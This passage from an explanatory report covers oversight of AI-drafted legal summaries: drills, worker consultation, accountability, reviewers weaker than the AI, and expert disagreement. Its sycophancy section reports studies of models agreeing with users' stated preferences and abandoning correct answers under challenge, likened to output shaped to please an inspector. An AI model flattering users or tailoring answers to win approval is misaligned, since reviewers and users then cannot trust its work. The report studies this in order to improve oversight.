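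In a monthly drill, each lawyer spends half an hour checking old summaries that contain real mistakes, then immediately sees which ones they missed. A drill can include five rare errors, when a lawyer might otherwise see one a year, and missing them can't harm a client. But lawyers are only practising how to find errors in a finished draft, and people who only do that may get worse at noticing issues missing from the draft.

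The third remedy is an apprenticeship that includes drafting. For the first six months, a trainee might write ten summaries a month without AI, compare each with the AI's version, and explain the differences to a senior lawyer. Trainees could still ask the AI about concepts or have it criticise a draft they had already written. The learning experiments support drafting before seeing the AI's version, though none of them lasted six months or involved lawyers.

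With lawyers' time at $100 an hour and trainees' at $50, the extra costs might be:

| Remedy | Extra cost a month | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two summaries each and a quarterly memo by hand | About $870 | Experienced lawyers' drafting and judgement | Few rare problems come up |
| Half-hour drills, with an hour to prepare them | $300 | Finding rare errors | Doesn't practise drafting |
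| Ten hand-written summaries, at two hours each | $1,000 per trainee | People who have never done the work | Slow, and takes up seniors' time |

The first two together cost about 12% of the $10,000 a month the team would spend checking every summary. If money is short, drills are the cheapest first step for experienced lawyers, but they are a poor substitute for drafting in a trainee's first year. Armstrong and Shah similarly advise employers to design jobs that people learn from and to train their judgement and knowledge of the field.

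AI can also do some of the teaching if it is designed to. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people learned about half a standard deviation more from a system built for teaching than from an ordinary chatbot. The system's advantage over a chatbot set up as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The team still has to check whether its practice is working. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, because good results with AI can hide a decline in unaided skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance on logic puzzles while using AI overstated what they could do afterwards on their own. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, versus 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

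The drills are better for this measurement than the hand-written summaries, because every drill contains known errors. If lawyers make a serious error in 2% of the hand-written summaries, eight a month will produce about two errors a year, far too few to show a trend. Twice a year, the team could give the lawyers 20 contracts with incorrect summaries, switch off all the AI tools, and compare the share of errors they find with the share they found six months before. If four lawyers judge the same 20 summaries, a drop from 70% to 65% could easily be chance, but a drop to 45% would be a good reason to schedule more practice.

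## Consulting workers and assigning responsibility

Managers should consult the lawyers before deciding how the team will use AI, because seeded errors, practice drills and twice-yearly tests without AI would all change the lawyers' jobs and create records of their mistakes. The lawyers also know things their managers may not, such as which suppliers hide price increases in a schedule. Someone also has to answer for the finished work, which is fair only if that person has enough control over it.

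### Consultation in industrial safety

ISO 45001, the international standard for managing health and safety at work, distinguishes consultation from participation. Consultation means seeking workers' views before making a decision, while participation means involving them in the decision itself. The standard emphasises consultation on matters such as safety policy, and participation in identifying hazards and investigating accidents, where the people doing the work often know most. For example, a manager consults lawyers by asking what they think of three AI tools. The lawyers participate if they help decide which contracts are too risky to delegate to AI.

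In Britain, unions that an employer recognises have been able to appoint safety representatives since 1978. The representatives can investigate complaints and inspect the workplace, and they get paid time off to do it. If two of them ask in writing, the employer must set up a safety committee within three months. The employer must also consult them in good time about the health and safety consequences of new technology, including while planning the change. Separate rules from 1996 cover workers without union representatives.

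The European Union's 1989 framework directive on safety at work similarly requires employers to consult workers or their representatives, when planning and introducing new technology, about how the choice of equipment will affect workers' safety and health. None of these rules gives workers a general veto. The rules apply only to health and safety, so they might cover a tool that doubles a lawyer's workload but not one that merely writes poor summaries. An office would have to choose, or agree by contract, to consult workers about how a tool affects the quality of its work.

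### Do safety committees reduce injuries?

Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, analysed a 1990 survey of British manufacturing workplaces. Those with joint committees whose worker members were all appointed by unions had about 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers than those where managers decided alone.

This comparison can't show that the committees prevented the injuries. A careful employer may welcome a committee and also buy safer machines. A dangerous factory may set up a committee because so many people get hurt there, which would make committees look harmful.

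Committees can also change the share of injuries that workers report. Suppose workers in a factory suffer 30 injuries a year and report a third of them, or 10. If a new committee cuts injuries to 24 and persuades workers to report half, the factory will record 12, a 20% increase, even though injuries fell by 20%.

Pennsylvania gives companies with a certified safety committee a 5% discount on their insurance against workplace injuries. Liu and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that companies with higher injury rates were more likely to join. They also found that injuries fell no more at companies that joined than at similar companies outside the programme. Injuries did fall at companies that trained their committee members as the programme required, but many companies did not comply with that and other requirements.

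The companies that trained their committee members may have been better run in other ways. Still, the result suggests that setting up a committee achieves little if its members aren't prepared. Lawyers who have seen only a vendor's demonstration can't say much about an AI tool's weaknesses. Before consulting them, the legal team could give them an hour with 20 flawed summaries of its own contracts.

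### The Politico arbitration

A union contract at the news organisation Politico required the company to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially affect journalists' duties, and to have humans oversee any AI used in newsgathering. Politico published AI-written live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. The union took both to arbitration.

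In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its contract's requirements for notice and human oversight. The arbitrator held that capturing a live event to summarise and publish it is newsgathering, so the company couldn't avoid the oversight clause by leaving journalists out of the process.

The ruling interprets one contract and doesn't bind other employers, but it shows that workers can enforce a promise of consultation when the contract sets a notice period and specifies which changes are covered. The oversight clause also protected readers, because it set a condition on what Politico published as well as what happened to its journalists' jobs.

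### A consultation procedure for AI

The mature AI projects that Armstrong and Shah saw often had the support of experts close to the work. This is limited evidence for consultation, because people may start supporting a project only once it works. Two of the tools that spread in hospitals helped write up patients' visits and prepare handovers between nurses' shifts. Armstrong and Shah suggest that staff may accept such tools because they already want the problem solved. Asking workers which problem to solve may therefore matter more than persuading them to like the solution.

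The legal team should consult its lawyers before it buys a tool, while it can still choose another one or none. The manager could ask:

- Which parts of this work would you gladly give up, and which do you want to keep?
- Which contracts go wrong in ways a newcomer wouldn't expect?
- How long does a proper check take?
- What should the tool record about you, and who should see it?

The first question matters because, as Armstrong and Shah found, some organisations provoked resistance by using AI for tasks that their workers enjoyed.

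During the pilot, the manager needs answers from more than the enthusiasts. A commercial property firm that Armstrong and Shah call Gamma first tried its AI tools on its best brokers. This didn't work, partly because experienced brokers with many contacts needed different things from brokers who were still learning. The legal team should include a trainee and a sceptic in its pilot, and ask everyone:

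- Which errors do you correct most often?
- What have you stopped reading carefully?
- Can you finish a check in fifteen minutes?
- Would you put your name on this summary?

After an incident, the people who missed the error should help investigate it. Useful questions include what they could see at the time, what made the error easy to miss, whether anyone had reported a similar one, and what change would have caught it. Asking only why someone failed to notice the error will probably lead them to apologize without helping to fix the problem.

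The manager should answer each proposal in writing before the decision is final and give a reason for any refusal. Three one-hour meetings with four lawyers cost $1,200. If the lawyers suggest a layout that saves one minute per summary, the team recovers that cost in about two months.

Consultation can be a formality when the people consulted get no written answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example from British schools in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020, the exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40% of results came out lower than teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, the regulator responded with non-disclosure agreements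 and limited engagement.

#### Who sees data on reviewers

Checking AI's work produces a lot of data about the people who check it, and some of it can be unexpectedly personal. A retailer that Armstrong and Shah call Tau gave shop staff a chatbot for questions about stock and products, but some employees asked it about their insecurities at work or problems with their team. Armstrong and Shah note that managers could learn things from these questions that workers had never told them. But employees who discover that managers read their questions may stop asking them, including useful ones about work they don't understand.

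The team should therefore agree who sees what before it collects anything:

| Record | Who sees names | Who sees only totals |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught and missed | The reviewer and the person who runs the drills | The manager |
| Time spent on each summary | The reviewer | The manager |
| Near-miss reports | The system's owner | The whole team |
| Questions typed into the AI | The reviewer, and an investigator after a serious incident | The system's owner |

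A manager who sees only totals may be unable to deal with a reviewer who persistently misses errors. If a reviewer's results stay poor for several months despite extra practice, the person who runs the drills could tell the reviewer and then the manager. A single month's score is too noisy to rely on.

### Consulting colleagues

Consultation can also simply mean asking a knowledgeable colleague. In Armstrong and Shah's cafeteria problem, the AI predicts what specialists would say from documents they have already written. Some firms have tried to use AI in place of asking colleagues. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, for instance, wanted AI to help assemble applications for new medicines so that its staff would not have to track down so many experts. It hoped to cut the time per application from about six months to three or four.

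A financial organisation told Armstrong and Shah it was concerned that AI use was associated with less collaboration. This is one employer's impression, and nobody measured the loss. A plausible reason for the concern is that asking colleagues, although it takes up their time, helps people learn from one another and builds an understanding that the team can use on later work. Someone who finishes a project alone with an AI may also enjoy it less.

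The AI can also be wrong about what a colleague would say, because documents show only what people wrote down. The draft memo about leaving a warehouse software contract early was based on the false assumption that the company had accepted no refunds for missed service targets. The person in accounts who processed the refunds could have corrected this in a minute.

The legal team could require two ten-minute calls for each memo, one to the colleague who manages the contract and one to whoever handles its payments. The AI can suggest the questions. Counting both people on each call, the calls take 40 minutes per memo, or about $67 at $100 an hour, and around $3,500 a year. They pay for themselves if they prevent one $20,000 error every five years or so, even without counting what the team learns from them.

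### What a responsible reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. They argue that a company has to assign oversight explicitly and train the people who do it.

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The person overseeing a system needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge its output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS separately asks organisations to allow enough time for review. Someone checking AI drafts therefore needs understanding, time, the power to reject a draft, and motivation.

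Besides knowing how to use the tool, the reviewer needs to understand contracts well enough to recognise a bad summary and have access to the contract itself. The EDPS recommends training people on examples of the system's failures.

Work schedules have to include time for checking. If a manager halves the time lawyers have to check each summary and they catch a smaller share of the errors, the additional errors they miss result from the manager's decision.

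People can have the formal power to refuse a system's output but be unable to use it in practice, as happened in Poland's job centres. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

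A team can't easily tell from its records whether reviewers feel free to refuse. If a lawyer reviewed one memo a week and 3% of memos deserved rejection, about one year in five would have no rejections even if the lawyer rejected every memo that deserved it. The team can learn more by asking what happened to the last person who refused to approve something. A lawyer who refused and then had to explain the missed deadline alone will probably be slower to refuse again.

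Motivation depends partly on what the employer rewards. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax and welfare records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that many processed them without a proper review, under targets that prioritized volume over accuracy. The EDPS also describes an experiment in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more likely to follow an AI's recommendations when it was designed to be fair. They tended to put their company's interests first.

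A legal team that pays a bonus for summaries completed per day would therefore undermine its own checks. It could instead set a minimum standard for checking and accept fewer summaries when the contracts are difficult.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since experts and people with training are also prone to this bias.

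Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using such a system at work. The article does not require employers to consult them, although other EU or national laws may.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys.

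Most drafting tools fall outside these articles because the Act classifies systems by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping a judge research the law and apply it to a case, but not summarising supplier contracts for a company. Similar software could therefore be high-risk in a court but not in a company's legal department. Even for a listed use, the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people.

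The legal team could still come under the Act unintentionally, because the list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. The tool that summarises contracts would be outside the list, but a second AI tool that scored the lawyers on how well they checked the summaries could be high-risk. A spreadsheet that counts seeded errors would not be high-risk, though data protection law would still apply to the lawyers' names and results.

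### Professional duties

Professional rules make lawyers responsible for AI-assisted work, whether or not the AI Act applies. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI says how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. It also says law firm managers should set clear policies and train their staff.

Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who presents a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), by a federal judge in Oklahoma, applies this duty to everyone who files there, including people without a lawyer. In an April 2026 order, Davis (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Texas, makes whoever signs an AI-assisted filing responsible for its content and assumes that nobody used AI unless the filing discloses it.

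Paying for a respected tool doesn't transfer responsibility to its maker. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) reports on a lawyer whose eight fake citations came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

Delegating the check to a colleague doesn't transfer responsibility for it. In Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles corporate disputes, a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and filed it with false quotations and invented statements of law. He blamed the failure on a paralegal's review. Will (2026) replied in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer's corrected brief had removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

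The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the tool, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November, the court fined him $2,500 for a lack of care and decided not to penalise the firm, according to the Bureau of AI, which keeps a register of AI incidents.

Before that decision, Will had ordered both the lawyer and the firm to explain themselves, because the court's rules normally hold a firm jointly responsible. Her questions are a good test of any team's records:

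- Who wrote the instructions to the AI, and when?
- How did its output get into the final document?
- What did the lawyer tell the people checking the citations to do?
- Did a lawyer read the cited text?
- Did the checkers' corrections reach the final version?
- What was the firm's written policy on AI, and how did staff learn about it?

The legal team should be able to answer these questions about last month's memo from its files alone. Rule 11 doesn't apply to the team's memos because they go to managers instead of courts, but the lawyers still have general duties to be competent and to supervise others.

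Doctors have similar obligations. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The doctor should be prepared to explain why they followed or rejected a recommendation. This is sensible because a doctor who had to justify only rejections would have a reason to follow the AI. The advice doesn't bind individual boards, but it shows what they may expect of doctors.

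### When the signatory sees the work too late

Courts have had to decide how far a signature makes someone responsible for others' work. The question often arises with local counsel, lawyers who belong to a court's bar and work with colleagues from elsewhere. Kearney (2026) notes in *Lifetime Well LLC v. Ibspot.com Inc* that local counsel in Philadelphia's federal court swear to ensure that their out-of-town colleagues follow the court's rules.

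In November 2026, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware had found that three lawyers violated professional conduct rules over a brief containing legal authorities invented by AI. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them but none against the local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

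The judge thus separated responsibility from punishment. The local counsel was still in breach despite receiving the work late, but his limited chance to check it and his willingness to admit fault seem to have counted in his favour. In February, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas similarly found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated or misrepresented authorities had broken Rule 11, but it released one of them from further sanctions.

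Leniency towards people who sign late could encourage them to avoid seeing a draft until the deadline. A federal court in Mississippi seems to have been less sympathetic to a lawyer who, according to *Nonexistent case citations on both sides rubberstamping by local counsel*, had implicitly let his colleague file documents in his name. He hadn't used AI himself and didn't know that she had. He admitted that he should have read the filings when the court's automatic notices arrived, and the court found that he too had violated his duties.

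The best remedy for the legal team is to require that the lawyer who will sign the memo receive the draft at least one clear working day before the manager needs it, because a full check takes a day. If the draft arrives later, the lawyer can postpone the memo or send it with a list of the claims nobody has checked. The person who caused the delay should have to explain it.

### The moral crumple zone

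A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had only limited control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

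In a later example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. But investigators also found that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive, even though decades of research on monitoring gave reason to expect that their attention would lapse. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

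The same thing could happen to someone who checks AI drafts. Suppose a manager gives a lawyer 60 summaries to approve in an afternoon, and one wrong renewal date gets through. The lawyer signed the approval, so an investigation that looks only for someone to blame will stop with the lawyer, and the company will keep the workload that made the error likely. The EDPS warns against using supervisors as scapegoats and recommends asking why the system and its procedures allowed the failure.

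The main reply is that clients can hold a named signatory to account. A client who relies on bad advice can't discipline a language model, and may have no contract with its vendor. If everyone involved was partly responsible, each can blame the others. A lawyer can lose their licence and usually has insurance. The signature also gives the lawyer some power, because the work can't go out without it.

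Accountability also gives reviewers a reason to check. Armstrong and Shah point out that a worker can use AI to produce work that looks impressive but is full of errors, with little risk that anyone will trace the errors back to the worker. They suggest random checks, like the extra screenings at airports.

A rough calculation shows why tracing errors matters. Suppose 5% of summaries have a serious error, a check catches 70% of them, and skipping a check saves effort the reviewer values at $25. Each check then has a 3.5% chance of preventing an escaped error, so checking is worthwhile for a purely self-interested reviewer only if an escaped error costs them more than about $700. The penalty for a traced error would have to exceed about $7,000 if the company traces only one error in ten, but only about $1,400 if it traces half.

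The figures shouldn't be taken as a scale of fines, since most lawyers also care about doing the job well, and harsh penalties would discourage them from reporting their own mistakes. Penalties also don't always work. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a lawyer whom a court had already sanctioned for citing made-up cases. His opponent told the court he had done it again, and the court ordered him to explain himself.

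Elish's argument and the reply are compatible if the signatory isn't the only person who answers. A client needs one person who will explain the error and see that someone corrects it. That person need not take all the blame. The legal team could divide responsibility according to what each person controls:

| What went wrong | Who answers for it | What they must control |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer skipped a required check | The reviewer | Enough time, the contract, and freedom to reject the draft |
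| Reviewers had half the time they needed | The manager | Staffing and deadlines |
| An untested instruction caused errors | The system's owner | The power to delay or reverse changes |
| The vendor changed the model without the agreed notice | The vendor, to the company | The model and its release date |
| The memo gave bad advice | The signatory, to whoever relied on it | The power to refuse to sign |

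Several rows can apply to the same error. A reviewer who followed the procedure and missed a well-hidden error shouldn't be punished, because even good reviewers miss some. The signatory should still tell the manager who relied on the memo, correct the advice and report the error to the system's owner.

If the person who signs off on the work lacks the time or the power to refuse, the company should provide what is missing or have someone else sign off. That person may have to be the manager who set the deadline.

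## Where the comparison with industry breaks down

A legal team can handle some peculiarities of AI by adjusting a single industrial method for each. It can sample amended contracts separately because errors cluster in them, rerun old tasks because vendors change their models, and give an AI checker the contract because the checker may otherwise miss what the drafter missed. Other differences between an office and a factory affect inspection, sampling and testing together, and most of them make these methods less reliable.

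### When the checker is weaker than the producer

An inspector with a gauge can reject a bad bolt without being able to make a good one. Someone checking an AI's analysis often has no equivalent tool and relies on their own judgement. If the AI's judgement is better, the reviewer's changes may make the work worse.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do short professional tasks, such as evaluating a vendor's contract. Some worked alone, and Merali randomly assigned each of the others one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. For the analytical tasks, which need no outside software, they also graded answers that 11 models wrote on their own.

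| Who did the analytical tasks | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| People with a model | 4.3 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |

The models' own grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, while the grades of people using the models stayed at about 4.35. People therefore improved on the weaker models' answers, but with the strongest models they submitted worse work than the models produced alone. The flat trend is uncertain because it comes from 167 submissions. Even so, the top of its 95% confidence interval is a rise of 0.27 points for the same increase in computing power, about half the models' estimated rate of improvement.

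Bad judgement is only one possible explanation. Participants earned $15 for a task and another $15 if it got a grade of 5 or more, so nobody earned more by turning a 5 into a 7. But the average grade was below 5, so the bonus can't explain why people with a strong model didn't submit its answer. Some may not have recognised how good that answer was, and others may never have got a full answer because they asked for only part of the task. The tasks took 20 to 60 minutes, and participants used the models through a chat window with few tools. They were also producing work with AI rather than checking a finished draft against a source.

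Other experiments show a similar pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the same researchers' 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found that combining the two helped when the person was stronger (g = 0.46) and hurt when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In the newer analysis, results were better when people and AI divided the work, but this is a correlation across very different studies.

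#### When the expert is wrong

A reviewer who disagrees with a strong model can't assume that the model is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that experts had already solved. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of about $2.30 each. The researchers at first thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions.

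Published tests have the same problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 98 questions from a well-known test, all of them questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. The question or its official answer was at fault in 86 cases and the model in 8. The share of faulty questions would be much lower in the test as a whole, because faults are most likely to turn up among questions that a strong model always "fails".

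Unreliable experts weaken more than the final check, because a regression set, a seeded error and an error rate on a control chart all depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 8 of 400 summaries (2%). A lawyer catches 70% of these but also wrongly "corrects" 5% of the good summaries. The check then removes five or six errors and adds about 20. If all errors are equally bad, the check helps only when the lawyer spoils fewer than about 1.4% of the good summaries.

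#### Should people stop checking?

The case for removing human review is stronger than it was a few years ago. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, describes a test of legal research in which four AI tools scored 74% to 78% and lawyers with ordinary search tools scored 69%. If a lawyer's corrections add more errors than they remove, the company is spending $25 per summary on review that lowers the quality of its summaries.

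The usual reply is that people supply goals, context and authority. Chandra and colleagues, whose results favour AI about as strongly as any, think experts still have to set the direction of research. In their experience, which they acknowledge they can't quantify, current agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to a more tractable problem when they get stuck. A lawyer may also know things that no document records, such as how much a director would really pay to get out of a contract. And someone has to be able to commit the company and answer for the advice. That person doesn't have to be the better analyst, just as a judge can rule on an engineer's evidence without knowing how to design a bridge.

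This reply is right, but it justifies less checking than people tend to think. People supply the goals and most of the context before the work starts, and their authority matters mainly at the end. None of the three is a reason for a lawyer to reread 400 renewal dates that a tool reads more accurately. People's advantage in context may also be shrinking, since a team can write much of that context down and give it to the AI.

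A better argument for checking is that people can improve on a strong tool when they can see its evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested software that helps a court check debt cases in which the person being sued has not responded. The software links each recommendation to quotations from the case file. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the software were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster than those without it. The students with the software also did better than the software alone on six of seven legal requirements, though this could be chance.

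Being able to question the AI may help too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with an AI improved by 16 to 24 percentage points, and they gained even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing when the advice was wrong.

The legal team can keep industry's rule that an inspector needs evidence to reject a part. A lawyer who changes an item in a summary should have to quote the clause that shows it was wrong. If tests show that the tool is better than the lawyers at finding some item, such as the start date, the lawyers can check only a sample of its answers for that item. They should still approve the purpose, the sources and the final advice.

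### Work without a measurable standard

Two good lawyers can disagree about whether a memo's advice is sound, whereas inspectors who measure a bolt with the same gauge will nearly always agree.

Trained people disagree even about much narrower questions. For the debt cases, Worledge and colleagues worked with judges and court attorneys on detailed guidelines, then trained law students to apply them to 188 files. The students found faults under five of the seven requirements, and on those five they agreed this often:

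| Requirement | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor's address | 95% | 0.77 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 97% | 0.65 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 0.61 |
| Last payment and time limit for suing | 88% | 0.60 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 92% | 0.50 |

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is lowest for the balance, even though raw agreement was 92%. This is because nearly every file met that requirement, so two people who gave verdicts at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 84% of the files.

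This much disagreement would make the legal team's control chart hard to read. If two lawyers disagree about 8% of summaries, and each makes mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong about 4% of the time. A perfect AI would then appear to have an error rate of 4%, close to the 5% the team thinks it is measuring. Taking the majority verdict of three people, as Worledge and colleagues did, would reduce this false error rate to about 0.5% but cost three times as much. The team could probably afford that for its regression set but not for its weekly samples.

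Factories also have standards that no gauge can check. A company that inspects paint or leather by eye can keep a sample of the worst finish it will accept, and have its inspectors judge the same pieces to see how often they agree. The legal team can keep a few summaries that are only just acceptable and a few that just fail. Once a year, all four lawyers could judge the same 20 summaries and discuss any they disagreed on. The judging would take about 20 hours, plus time for the discussion.

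Reference samples help when there is a right answer that people sometimes miss, but not when informed people weigh the same facts differently. One lawyer might advise leaving the warehouse software contract because the supplier is unreliable, while another might advise staying because a dispute would cost more than the bad service. A majority vote would show only which view is more common. The team can still check the facts, figures and reasoning behind each view, but it should set out the disagreement in the memo and leave the choice to the manager. Any error rate for memos then covers only the facts, figures and reasoning.

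### Output shaped to please its inspector

Developers train language models partly on people's preferences, whereas a factory doesn't adjust a steel bracket to suit its inspector's opinions. After a model has learned to predict text, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and reward the model for producing similar ones. If people prefer to hear that they are right, this training can lead to sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. A reviewer's approval is then weaker evidence of quality, because developers trained the model partly to win approval.

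Current models still tend to favor the user's stated preference. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. When the user claimed to have settled on an option, models were on average 24 percentage points more likely to agree that it was the better choice. The effect appeared in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models had become less likely to agree when a question ended in "right?", yet they still agreed with a plain statement of the same preference. They may have learned to resist the phrasing more than the preference itself. The questions had no right answers, so the study can't show how many errors this tendency causes.

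Sycophancy causes errors when a user insists on something false. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told one version of GPT-5.4 mini to put accuracy before agreement and gave another version no special instructions. Under repeated challenges, the version told to prioritize accuracy answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the other. But in two studies with about 400 people in total, users found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. A legal team that chose a tool by asking its lawyers which they liked might therefore choose the less accurate one.

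It is less clear that human approval is the main cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often in cases where agreement was appropriate. The study also found that, across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Training after the text-prediction stage still seems to matter. Parikh examined four openly published training processes and found that models became more agreeable towards hesitant users than confident ones only after this later training.

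Sycophantic advice can also be useful. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions with and without an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the option a person already leaned toward than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made them slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 other models and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time.

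Some manufacturers have also designed products to look good to inspectors. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. European regulators now also test cars on the road. The equivalent for the legal team is to judge summaries against the contracts and give little weight to how satisfied people are with the summaries.

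The lawyers can also avoid telling the AI what they hope to hear, by asking "Can the company leave early?" instead of "We can leave early, can't we?" The team can keep user profiles out of the memo tool and have the agent argue both sides before it reaches a conclusion. If a lawyer questions an answer and the AI changes it, she should ask which words in the contract justify the change, because the AI may have been right the first time.

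### A good record on a different task

A factory press makes one kind of bracket at a time, but a language model might summarise a lease, research a memo and email a supplier in a single morning. If it does one of these tasks well, that is only weak evidence that it will do the others well.

In Merali's experiment, AI raised grades by 0.82 points on analytical tasks and by 0.27 on tasks that needed several steps in other software, a difference that could be due to chance. AI also raised earnings, which reflected both speed and quality, by $1.58 a minute on the analytical tasks and $0.34 on the others, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. Today's agents have far better tools, so they would probably do better on the second kind of task, though not necessarily equally well on both.

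Reviewers can be better at some checks than others, even within one document. With the court software's help, the law students rejected 17 of the 18 files in which the request did not match the complaint, but only 3 of the 6 with a faulty chain of ownership. Six files are too few to estimate a rate. But the students were right about the chain of ownership in 93% of all files, so someone who saw only that figure would not have known that they missed half of the faulty ones.

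Statistical quality control requires many more checks when the items differ this much. The 60 clean checks that support an error rate below 5% would cover only one type of contract. Doing the same for ten types would take 600 checks, more than the month's output. For the weekly memo, a year without a serious error would support only the claim that fewer than about 6% of memos have one. Even that claim holds only if the memos were all alike and the vendor didn't change the model.

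A good record can also make people trust the AI too much on a new task. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, show mathematically that when people overrate an AI, making it larger can worsen the results they achieve with it. How often this happens in real offices is unknown.

Some industries also make products that differ from one another. A shipyard qualifies a welder for a range of metals, thicknesses and positions rather than testing them on every joint first, and it requires a new test for work outside that range. The legal team could similarly qualify its AI for supplier contracts in English of up to 50 pages with no more than two amendments, and fully check the AI's work on anything else until it has tested the AI more widely.

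An AI's failure on one task is better evidence of how it will do on other tasks than a success is. If the AI ignores amendments to leases, it may well ignore amendments to software licences, so the team should check those next. The team still has to test the licences even if the AI handles leases correctly.

### Time to wait and try again

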